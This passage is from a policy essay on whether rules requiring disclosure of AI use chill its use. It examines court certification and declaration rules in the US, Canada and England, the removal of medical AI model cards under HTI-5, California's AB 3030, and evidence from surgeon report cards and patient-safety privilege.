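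The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to withdraw the order in his case as unconstitutional, arguing that it forced him to speak, violated his rights to due process and equal protection, and encroached on his work product, the material a party prepares for a lawsuit and can normally keep from the other side. Wang rejected all of these arguments as "without merit" in April 2026. *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes her ruling and agrees with it. Courts have always required lawyers to include certain statements in briefs, such as word counts and certificates of service, and the post explains that the First Amendment generally does not restrict such rules.

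The ruling does little to settle whether certification rules deter people from using AI. Wang was judging her own order, and she dismissed the objections in a sentence. The plaintiff also complained of compelled speech, which is a different claim, since a certificate requirement can be constitutional and still deter someone from using AI for a useful edit.

A few weeks earlier, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the same district had ruled on work-product protection in *Morgan v. V2X*. She held that it covers an unrepresented litigant's use of AI to prepare a case but does not let him conceal which tool he used, according to Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026). Wang's order is consistent with that ruling because it does not ask for anyone's prompts. An order to hand over prompts would be harder to defend and would give a cautious lawyer a much stronger reason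 to avoid chatbots.

### Canada's missing declarations

The best figures on whether lawyers obey such a rule come from Canada's Federal Court, where most cases now concern immigration. On 20 December 2023, Chief Justice Paul Crampton began requiring a signed declaration with any document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content. In May 2024, he promised that judges would not draw negative inferences from a declaration.

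The court received very few declarations of AI use. Schmitz (2024) reports in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* that it had received two by November 2024, one in English and one in French. Crampton put the number for the whole year at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, according to National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*.

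Nobody knows how many of those filings involved AI, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess. Suppose the share was only 10%:

28,000 × 10% = 2,800 filings that used AI

2,800 ÷ 4 = 700

If AI played a part in 10% of the 28,000 filings, at most one user in 700 declared it, or about one in 930 if there were three declarations rather than four. If the share was 1%, at most one user in 70 declared it. Half of the users could have obeyed the rule only if AI played a part in no more than eight filings.

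Crampton offered three explanations: people were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first is hard to believe. He said in an interview that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). People at conferences may be keener on technology than most lawyers, and some may use AI at work but not in court documents, but neither would fully explain the gap between half a room and four filings.

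Some of the silence probably came from ignorance of the rule or confusion about it. In November 2024 the court posted videos of judges explaining the rule, and the English one had just over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it. In that video Justice Alan Diner advised people to ask whether AI was doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Asking a chatbot for the leading cases requires a declaration, even if a human then confirms that they exist. Using a grammar checker or legal research software does not. That leaves lawyers unsure whether to declare their use of research software that contains generative AI, which is the problem the Institute for Justice had raised about Westlaw. Diner also asked lawyers who take over a case to find out whether their predecessors had used AI, and to declare any suspicion they could not resolve.

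Lawyers who did know the rule still had reasons to ignore it. The promise of no negative inferences binds judges, but Crampton said declarations were meant to let the other side pay more attention to the citations and evidence, so a lawyer who declares AI use invites her opponent to look for mistakes. Diner added that judges and their clerks could do their own checking. This is close to the extra scepticism that the Institute for Justice expected careful lawyers to fear, even though it isn't a negative inference.

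So the Canadian figures give much more support to the Institute for Justice's prediction that lawyers would hide their AI use than to its prediction that they would stop. If fear of declaring had driven nearly everyone away from AI, the conference audiences would not be raising their hands to say they use it.

The figures can't rule out a smaller chill, however. Suppose that people would have used AI in 4,000 filings without the rule, and that the rule deterred 1,200 of those uses. The court would have seen three or four declarations from the remaining 2,800. It would have seen the same number if the rule had deterred nobody, so it can learn almost nothing from the declarations about the people who stopped using AI.

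The reasons people did not declare AI use offer a clue to how much the rule discouraged it. If most people who failed to declare it did not know about the rule, the chilling effect must have been small, because a rule cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. Deliberate concealment would be a worse sign, since the fear that led some lawyers to hide their AI use may also have led more honest ones to stop using AI.

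### Punishing lawyers who do not declare

After the promise failed to produce declarations, the court turned to penalties and warnings. In June 2025 an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to personally pay $100 in costs for failing to disclose that he had used AI in a written argument, the court's first such order. That October, when very few lawyers had declared AI use, Crampton told Schmitz that the court "won't hesitate" to impose larger sums or to make lawyers explain why it should not hold them in contempt.

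The court caught this lawyer because his document cited two fake cases, a trace that careful users don't leave. If fake citations are the main way of catching people, the threat of punishment falls mostly on careless lawyers, as it should under a well-designed rule. But the court could already have punished him for citing cases that do not exist, so the duty to declare AI use only added a second offence. And a scrupulous lawyer who reads about contempt proceedings doesn't know that her own risk is tiny, so she may be the one who stops using AI.

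Most Canadian courts and tribunals don't require lawyers to disclose AI use. In *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026), a former litigator found that 167 of the 249 bodies had no AI policy in July 2026, and only 19 required disclosure. The required disclosure ranges from a single sentence at the Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board to a list of the affected paragraphs, with an explanation, at the Alberta Utilities Commission. British Columbia's Provincial Court requires disclosure only when a judge asks for it.

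Ontario has come closest to the Institute for Justice's alternative. Its civil rules require every factum (a written argument) to include a certificate that the authorities are authentic. The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, so signing the certificate reveals nothing about how the lawyer worked.

Macintosh Zheng favours disclosure with a promise of no adverse inference, because otherwise some litigants may stay silent about using AI. The Federal Court made that promise for most of 2024, and nearly all litigants stayed silent anyway. His other suggestions seem more useful. Courts would show people how to look up a case instead of just telling them to verify it, and would let them correct their own mistakes. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board already tells parties to correct the record as soon as they discover an error.

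### How common are invented citations?

Courts that demand declarations are responding to a growing problem. Macintosh Zheng reports that Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged fictitious citations in 186 decisions by early July 2026, up from just over 111 in his March count.

The true number of filings with invented cases must be higher, since the count includes only those that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more often. The count also can't show whether declarations help, because it doesn't separate the 19 bodies that require them from the rest.

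A declaration is supposed to save effort by telling people which filings to check. It can't do that with four declarations in 28,000 filings. An opponent who relied on declarations would skip thousands of AI-assisted documents, so she has to check every citation anyway. Judges can also punish a bad filing without knowing who or what wrote it. In September 2026, a Florida federal judge called a cannabis company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" and warned the company's in-house lawyer about chatbots, according to Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse*.

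### Why England and Wales would question witnesses but not advocates

The most carefully reasoned refusal comes from the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. According to its web page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the Council agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI in court documents. The group published its consultation paper in February 2026.

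The group sorted documents by whose words they are supposed to contain. A skeleton argument, which outlines a party's legal case, is a lawyer's work, and the lawyer who signs it is professionally responsible for every line. If she cites an invented case, the court can make her pay costs, refer her to her regulator or, in a serious case, refer her to the police. The group therefore proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in skeleton arguments or in the documents that set out a claim or defence, provided these name the responsible lawyer.

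The group also had practical reasons. Lawyers' software increasingly has AI built in, so it may soon be hard to tell when anyone has used it. A declaration could lead to further questions and add to delays. The group was also wary of making lawyers name their tools, since this might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. October 2025 guidance for judges had already advised that a lawyer who uses AI responsibly normally has no reason to mention it.

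A witness statement is different because it should be in the witness's own words. If a chatbot makes a hesitant memory sound certain, it has changed the evidence, and checking citations won't reveal that. For trial statements prepared with a lawyer's help, the group proposed a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Experts may properly use AI, but they would have to explain how. The paper cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% had used AI in that role. It also cites an American case in which an expert's AI-drafted report contained misinformation.

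In a mid-2026 update, quoted in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*, the group asked whether statements of truth and cross-examination were sufficient safeguards without a declaration. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group was also considering whether disclosure would "enhance, rather than complicate" the work of the courts.

The final report, published in October 2026, kept the main distinction between witnesses and lawyers. Witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, and experts would disclose AI use in enough detail for the other side to test it, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in arguments or name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice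 Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The group also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI, a possibility it had raised in February. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to put these recommendations into effect.

The declaration for witnesses will reduce some AI use. The report bars no particular tool, according to Carolino (2026) in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, but a witness whose chatbot rewrote her account could not honestly sign the declaration. That deterrence is intended, because the declaration is meant to keep the chatbot's words out of her evidence. It could also discourage uses it isn't meant to prevent. Lawyers say that even routine preparation and research might count as AI "influencing" a statement, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*.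 For example, a witness could decide it was safer not to use a chatbot to put old emails in date order.

### People without lawyers

The Civil Justice Council's working group took the chilling-effect argument most seriously for people who represent themselves. In its February paper, the group said that regulating their AI use is especially difficult because AI may improve access to justice, which makes discouraging it undesirable "as a matter of policy". A chatbot may be the only source of advice some of them have. The group also did not want to deter people who cannot pay a translator from using AI to translate.

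These litigants have more to lose than lawyers do if a rule discourages them from using AI. A lawyer can draft without a chatbot, but someone facing eviction alone may have nobody else to ask. They are also more likely to be misled, because they rarely know how to check a citation. Nor can a professional body discipline them. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, told the consultation that unreliable answers from general chatbots such as ChatGPT had already caused significant problems for the courts and for the people relying on those answers.

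The working group considered whether a declaration might at least warn judges that a document could be wrong, but noted that people might ignore the requirement. Canada's experience suggests that they would. Unrepresented litigants were outside the group's remit, so it left the question open in February. In October it recommended that the Council and the rule committee urgently consider guidance for these litigants.

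Its chair, Sir Colin Birss, has suggested a strict page limit on setting out a case. He argued that this would help judges who are struggling with long AI-drafted claims, according to Rose (2026) in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*. Courts would not need to ask about AI, because the limit would apply equally to a rambling handwritten claim. It would do nothing about invented cases, but it would give nobody a reason to hide their use of a chatbot or to stop using one.

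Courts can also give people a reason to disclose AI use by letting them recover what they spent on it. In November 2026, a High Court judge let successful litigants without a lawyer recover the £1,488 cost of a subscription to an AI legal research tool, according to Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*.

### What do judges disclose about their own use of AI?

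Judges who require lawyers to declare AI use are often less specific about their own. In its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Canada's Federal Court promises not to use AI in its judgments without first consulting the public. It also discloses that AI tools now assist the specialists who translate its decisions. This disclosure is general, whereas a lawyer who files an AI translation must declare it in the particular case. The court can point out that its specialists remain responsible for the translation and that it has a system of quality control, but a careful lawyer who checks her own translation could say much the same.

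The court is also testing AI for bench memos, the summaries that clerks write to prepare judges for a case. It gave judges memos by clerks and by AI on the same topics, and they preferred the AI's almost a quarter of the time, Crampton told Schmitz. Clerks were not yet using AI to draft real memos.

Other authorities also focus more on what AI may do in court than on labelling each use. A position statement for judges in England and Wales lets AI support court work but not replace judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The Victorian Law Reform Commission in Australia goes further, recommending that courts notify people when AI makes or materially influences a decision that significantly affects their rights, and publish an annual list of their AI tools.

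There is a good argument for holding judges to the stricter standard. When a lawyer cites an invented case, her opponent and the judge can catch it before it affects the result, but a judge's order citing one may take effect before anyone notices. In the Fifth Circuit itself, a judge has questioned why an appeals panel should keep in place an order that blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes and contained AI hallucinations. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that the judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

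Crampton's caution about his colleagues also complicates the Institute for Justice's example. He had no objection to judges using spellcheckers or editing tools with some AI in them. But he said the court should "think very carefully" if a judge wanted AI to cut a 30-page draft to 15 pages, because that begins to affect the substance of the decision. The careful lawyer in the Institute for Justice's example asked ChatGPT for much the same thing on a smaller scale. He wanted a shorter version with the same meaning, and he would have to check whether he got one.

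## How has the argument been used in medicine?

In American medicine, the main disclosure duty fell on the companies that sell software to hospitals, whereas courts asked lawyers and litigants to disclose their own use of AI. In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), finalised the HTI-1 rule. It covered predictive tools supplied with certified health record software, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis and scores for the likelihood of readmission. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to HHS (2023), certified software supported the care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

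From January 2025, vendors had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and give users 31 facts about each one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Together the facts made up a model card, a standard summary of an AI system. Before switching on a sepsis alert, for example, a children's hospital could check whether anyone had tested it on children, but the hospital did not have to tell patients anything.

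The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it. The December 2025 proposal, HTI-5, would have cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It cuts only 14 criteria, but it ends the model-card and risk-management requirements from 28 December 2026.

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed removing the card requirement, and its letter lists four reasons ONC gave for the proposal. ONC said that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards, and that the benefits it had expected from transparency had not appeared. It also said that technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme did not have to produce cards, a difference that certified vendors called "unacceptable", and that removing the requirement would promote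 innovation by reducing the burden on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC said in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

Only the claim about innovation and investment is a chilling-effect argument. The other reasons could all be true even if the rule had never deterred anyone from building or using a tool.

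### Did anyone use the model cards?

ONC wrote in its proposal that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at any of the 31 facts. This doesn't show that nobody looked, since hospitals had no obvious reason to publish records of what their staff read, and the requirement was less than a year old. Vendors could presumably have counted how often users opened the cards.

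Still, the claim that few doctors read the cards on a busy ward is plausible, and Nonalgorithmic accepts it. The objection is that doctors were never the main readers. Some commenters on the proposal said the cards were really for the teams that govern, buy and check the safety of a hospital's software. HTI-1 required developers to make the information available to "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive reported in 2023. Low readership among doctors is therefore poor evidence that the cards were useless.

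It matters more whether the cards changed what hospitals did. ONC said it had no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on local patients, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). ONC's opponents did not supply any. California's attorney general opened an inquiry into hospital algorithms in August 2022, and many hospitals told his office that they had little insight into how their tools worked and relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. But that inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so it is better evidence that hospitals needed the information than that they used it.

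The California Department of Justice also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But people who join such a group probably care about transparency more than most, and the rating didn't commit them to anything. The coalition also put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, which is stronger evidence of demand. This also helps ONC's case, though, since large hospital systems can apparently get cards without a federal rule.

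Smaller hospitals may not be able to get vendors to provide model cards. ONC responded to a similar problem in another part of HTI-5. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after small and rural providers said they lacked the bargaining power to get those protections written into their contracts, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that praises the final rule. Gayed argues that the government should guarantee the security features that buyers can't easily check and let vendors decide how to explain their AI. But a rural hospital can't easily check how a vendor trained a sepsis alert either, and it has no more bargaining power when it asks for a model card than when it asks for security protections.

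ONC's suggestion that other authorities could look after safety has a similar weakness. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. That leaves the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age. Model cards are an easy way to find out, so hospitals will find the rule harder to obey without them. Lawyers, by contrast, could obey the existing rules on checking their filings without the Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate.

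### How much will the removal save?

HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $108.1 million a year from 2027 onwards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that this is worth $1.55 billion today if the savings continue forever and HHS discounts future savings at 7% a year. The arithmetic is roughly

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = $1.54 billion

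The headline figure depends heavily on the assumption that the savings last forever. If they lasted ten years, because the technology changed or a later government restored the requirements, the same method would give about $760 million.

These savings come from all 14 removed criteria and seven revised ones, so they are not an estimate of what model cards cost. They are also slightly larger than the $1.53 billion that Healthcare Dive reported for the original proposal, even though that proposal would have removed 34 criteria. Perhaps the criteria that ONC decided to keep cost very little, or perhaps ONC changed its method.

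Pennic attributes the savings to lower compliance and testing overhead for developers. A full estimate would subtract the cost of work that shifts to hospitals. If 4,000 hospitals each spent 40 extra hours a year, at $100 an hour, asking vendors for facts that a model card used to contain, the cost would be $16 million a year, or about 15% of the projected saving from the whole rule. It could be a much larger share of the saving from model cards alone.

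### Did the rule deter any useful tools?

The argument about innovation succeeds only if the cards kept a useful tool off the market or out of a hospital. No such tool appears in the reasons that the California Department of Justice quotes from the proposal, or in the accounts of the final rule by Nonalgorithmic, Pennic and Gayed. The final rule's opening pages, in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predict that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. That forecast is reasonable, but it is about certification in general.

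The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health record software, welcomed several of ONC's changes and said they would help developers and providers. Its statement did not mention model cards or any product that a member had delayed.

AI in medicine appears to have kept growing under the rule. Oracle, one of the largest vendors, had a new AI-based record system certified in 2025, according to Gayed. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared 295 AI-enabled devices in 2025 and that two-thirds of clinicians now use AI in their work. These figures don't rule out a chilling effect, because HTI-1 did not cover most of those devices, Oracle can handle paperwork that a start-up can't, and even more new tools might have appeared without the rule. But a government that says a burden discouraged investment should be able to identify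 someone who invested less.

Gayed reports that another of ONC's reasons was that the requirements affected only a relatively small group of developers. This makes the cards less useful as a general safeguard, but it also limits how much they could have held back innovation.

The complaint about unequal treatment is more promising evidence of distortion. If a vendor has to document a tool inside certified record software while a competitor sells a similar tool separately without a card, some tools will probably move outside the certified system, and hospitals would get them without the card. Extending the requirement to the competitor would have fixed this just as well as abolishing it did, although ONC's certification programme covers only developers who choose to join.

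Several commenters thought disclosure would increase the use of AI. WEDI (2026), a health IT industry group, told ONC that healthcare providers were adopting AI at "the speed of trust and not at the speed of investment and innovation". It said providers needed information about testing results and data sources. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the healthcare sector wanted HHS to help it evaluate AI tools. If distrust is the main reason hospitals don't buy these tools, removing model cards could slow adoption. WEDI had no measurements to show this either, so ONC was choosing between two forecasts.

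### Who objected to the removal, and what were they afraid of losing?

A large majority of those who commented on the model cards wanted to keep them, according to Nonalgorithmic. In *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), AMIA, a professional society for medical informatics, supported the goal of reducing burden but warned that removing the AI transparency criteria along with so many others could create unintended risks.

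The California Department of Justice gave the clearest example of a harm that disclosure might prevent. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a widely used algorithm that picked out patients for extra care, using high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A hospital reading a good model card might have noticed that the tool predicted spending, not illness. But it might have missed the significance of this, since the researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health.

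AAJ (2026), the American trial lawyers' association, was instead concerned that an injured patient would struggle to learn why her caregivers had followed or ignored a tool's advice if the information behind that advice was no longer available. Keeping that information available helps the patient, but it also gives a cautious vendor or hospital a reason to dislike the cards. If a card showed that a tool performs poorly on elderly patients, an elderly patient could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. In the terms used earlier, the card adds to L, the expected legal exposure. ONC could have made a more specific chilling-effect argument from this fear of lawsuits than it did from the paperwork burden.

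HTI-5 also ends the requirement that vendors manage the risks of their predictive tools, including certification checks on whether they watched for declining performance. A separate Medicare experiment called WISeR, which is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, suggests what such checks can find. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, as Nonalgorithmic reports from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%, reversing more than half of the AI's non-approvals. A model card written before launch would not have contained that figure, so there is a case for replacing some of the 31 facts with regular reports on how a tool performs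 in use.

### When should patients be told?

California's disclosure duty works quite differently from HTI-1. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when clinics, hospitals or doctors' offices use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. They must tell the patient in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover appointment reminders, bills, or any message that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed.

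A clinic that dislikes the label can use the exemption to avoid it. For example, if a clinic uses AI to draft replies to patients' questions about side effects, and fears that patients will distrust anything marked as AI, it can have a nurse check each draft and send it without the label. The clinic's fear of the label then leads to more checking, which is presumably what the law's supporters want. The law would have a chilling effect only if the clinic gave up a harmless service because it could not afford the checking and would not accept the label. An example might be an automatic answer at 2 a.m. to a simple question about taking a pill with food.

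The exemption has the same drawback as the certificate that the Institute for Justice suggested to the Fifth Circuit. The reader isn't told about the AI, so protection against errors depends on how carefully the clinician checked. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies, some with errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited, in replies that AB 3030 would treat as reviewed.

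Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu argue in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) that the duty to tell patients should instead depend on how much physical harm a mistake could cause and whether patients could act on the information. On this view, a hospital has little reason to announce that AI helped arrange its cleaning rota, but a strong reason to tell a patient that a chatbot will give her mental health advice, since bad advice could hurt her and she might prefer a person.

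The two approaches can disagree. If a surgeon reviews an AI's recommendation and then sends it to the patient in a letter, AB 3030 requires no label. Under Mello and colleagues' test, the patient may still have a claim to know, because the stakes are high and the patient could ask for a second opinion. Their test protects patients' choices better but is harder to apply, because a hospital lawyer can find out whether a nurse read a message much more easily than whether a patient could have used the information. That uncertainty might lead cautious hospitals to disclose everything, or to avoid the tools in doubtful cases.

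### Do patients and colleagues think less of AI-assisted care?

Patients seem to mind AI-drafted messages only a little. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people from a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, published in JAMA Network Open. Respondents read replies to a routine refill request, a question about side effects and a question about possible cancer. Humans had written some of the replies and AI had drafted others, and the researchers varied what they told respondents about who wrote them.

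Respondents rated the AI drafts 0.30 points higher than human replies on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by roughly 0.1 points. If the two effects simply add together, patients at a clinic that uses AI drafts and tells them so would still be about 0.2 points more satisfied than patients who get human replies. More than three-quarters of respondents were satisfied whatever the researchers told them about the author. However, respondents judged imaginary cases, and satisfaction doesn't show that a reply was correct. An AI draft might please people because it is longer and warmer.

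Doctors have more reason to fear the judgment of other doctors. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues had 276 practising clinicians each read one of three versions of a case and rate a fictional physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| How the physician used generative AI | Average rating for clinical skill |
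|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for the decision | 3.79 |

The drop of 2.14 points for relying mainly on AI is large, but some of it may be justified. Clinicians have good reason to doubt a colleague who lets a chatbot make her decisions, and if their disapproval stops her, that is intended deterrence. The drop of 0.94 points for using AI to check a decision is more worrying. A physician who reaches her own conclusion and then asks an AI whether she has missed anything is being careful, but clinicians still rated her lower than one who never asked, even though they said generative AI was useful for ensuring accuracy.

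Like the workplace experiments described earlier, this study measures what colleagues think, not whether anyone gives up AI. Many clinicians already use AI despite the stigma, though it may affect when they use it and whether they admit it. The results suggest that it matters who sees a disclosure. A note to patients under AB 3030 may do little harm, but a note in the medical record that every colleague can see could discourage a doctor from asking an AI for a second opinion.

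### What happened when states published surgeons' death rates?

Medicine's best evidence that disclosure can deter good care comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards showing how many of each hospital's and surgeon's patients died after coronary bypass operations. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment captures everything a surgeon sees at the bedside.

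Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year and two of them die. Ten more patients arrive who are much sicker than the state's formula estimates. Each has a 40% chance of dying without the operation and a 20% chance with it. Operating on all ten would save two lives on average, but it would raise the surgeon's death rate from 2% to 3.6%. If she worries about her published score, she has a reason to turn them away.

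*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards, using national records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. As well as bypass patients, the study followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not change who was in that group. Death rates among bypass patients alone would have been misleading, since they fall if surgeons choose healthier patients, even if nobody receives better care.

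The researchers found that the report cards caused surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients for bypass surgery. The cards also improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

This is a true chilling effect, because nobody forbade surgeons to operate on very sick patients and the operations would have done good. In a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein, published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients because of the reports, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for these patients. Supporters of HTI-5 offered no comparable evidence about model cards.

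Other researchers dispute how harmful the report cards were. Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that elderly New Yorkers did not lose access to bypass surgery, and that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. Deaths may have fallen because surgeons operated on healthier people, a possibility that Dranove and colleagues designed their method to address. But they used insurance claims, which contain less detail about how sick patients are than the clinical records New York collected, and their study ended only a few years after the first report cards.

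Later work found benefits that take time to appear. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found that New York hospitals publicly identified as having high death rates attracted fewer patients and then improved. Both findings could be right, because publication may have pushed those hospitals to do better while making some surgeons avoid the riskiest patients. A study of heart attack patients in the first few years would mostly detect the second effect.

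New York later reduced the problem while continuing to publish its reports. Starting in 2006, its reports on angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries, excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. McCabe and colleagues (2016) found that doctors then performed the procedure on more of these patients, and that fewer of them died in hospital. The increase in treatment is further evidence that the earlier reports had deterred it.

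The comparison with AI is limited because report cards named individual surgeons and scored them on patient deaths, whereas an HTI-1 model card described a product to its buyers. A vendor could not improve its card by turning away sick patients. The comparison would be closer for a rule that published each AI tool's error rate. A vendor might then advise hospitals to use its sepsis alert only on straightforward cases, leaving the patients who most needed an early warning without one.

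### Can confidentiality remove the fear?

Surgeons may improve without public exposure. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) studied Pennsylvania's report cards and separated surgeons' response to losing business from their response to learning how they compared with their peers. The response to peer comparison was about four times as large. This suggests that private feedback could achieve much of what publication does, while giving surgeons less reason to avoid difficult patients.

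In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The institute argued that staff would report more errors if the reports could not be used against them. Congress responded by giving such reports legal protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

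Under the Act, a hospital can send a report of an error or near miss to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by HHS that collects such reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. If a hospital sends in a nurse's report that two drugs with similar packaging keep getting mixed up, the report and the analysis of it become privileged. With narrow exceptions, a patient's lawyer cannot obtain them or use them in court, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals identifiable information from them can be fined. The privilege does not cover the patient's own medical record, so the hospital cannot hide what happened by reporting it.

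The privilege lowers L without reducing what safety experts learn, so it is a more precise remedy than abolishing a reporting duty. A 2019 review by HHS's inspector general found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those thought it valuable. The number of extra reports the privilege produced is harder to determine, because a rise could mean that staff had become more candid or that they had made more mistakes, and outsiders cannot read the reports to find out.

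The confidentiality that encourages this candour also means the public knows less. An injured patient can learn from her record that she received the wrong drug, but she may not learn that the hospital had already investigated three similar cases. People choosing a hospital cannot compare hospitals' error reports. The national database meant to pool the reports, with names removed, did not open to the public until 2019, 14 years after the Act.

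In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of a hospital's "adverse medical incidents". A Jacksonville hospital argued that the federal Act let it withhold such records because it had placed them in its patient safety system. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), holding that records that state law requires a hospital to keep do not become privileged this way. The decision protects access to information, but it also gives Florida nurses less assurance that their reports will stay confidential.

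A hospital could use the same system for AI. If its sepsis alert kept missing patients with kidney disease, the hospital could report this to a patient safety organisation without giving evidence to those patients' lawyers. Other hospitals in the organisation might learn of the fault and check their own alerts. But the Act protects reports by healthcare providers, so a software vendor's own records of the fault would generally not be privileged, and the vendor would still have a reason not to record it. Hospitals outside the organisation could keep buying the alert without hearing of the problem, and federal rules no longer require the vendor to list the tool's known risks.

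## How has the argument fared in finance, where records and audits are long established?

American brokers and banks had to keep records, test their models and explain credit refusals long before they used modern AI. Most of these duties don't mention AI, but they apply to a message, a model or a decision regardless of what produced it. If keeping records were enough to deter companies from adopting useful technology, the damage should be easy to see in finance.

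### Rules that cover AI without naming it

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. Its Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep their business communications for at least three years, either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail of every change. If a broker's chatbot answers a customer's question about a bond fund, the broker has to keep the answer as it would an employee's email. FINRA, which supervises brokers, first treated AI agents as a separate category in its 2026 oversight report, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026). FINRA holds firms responsible for any decision that generative AI influences.

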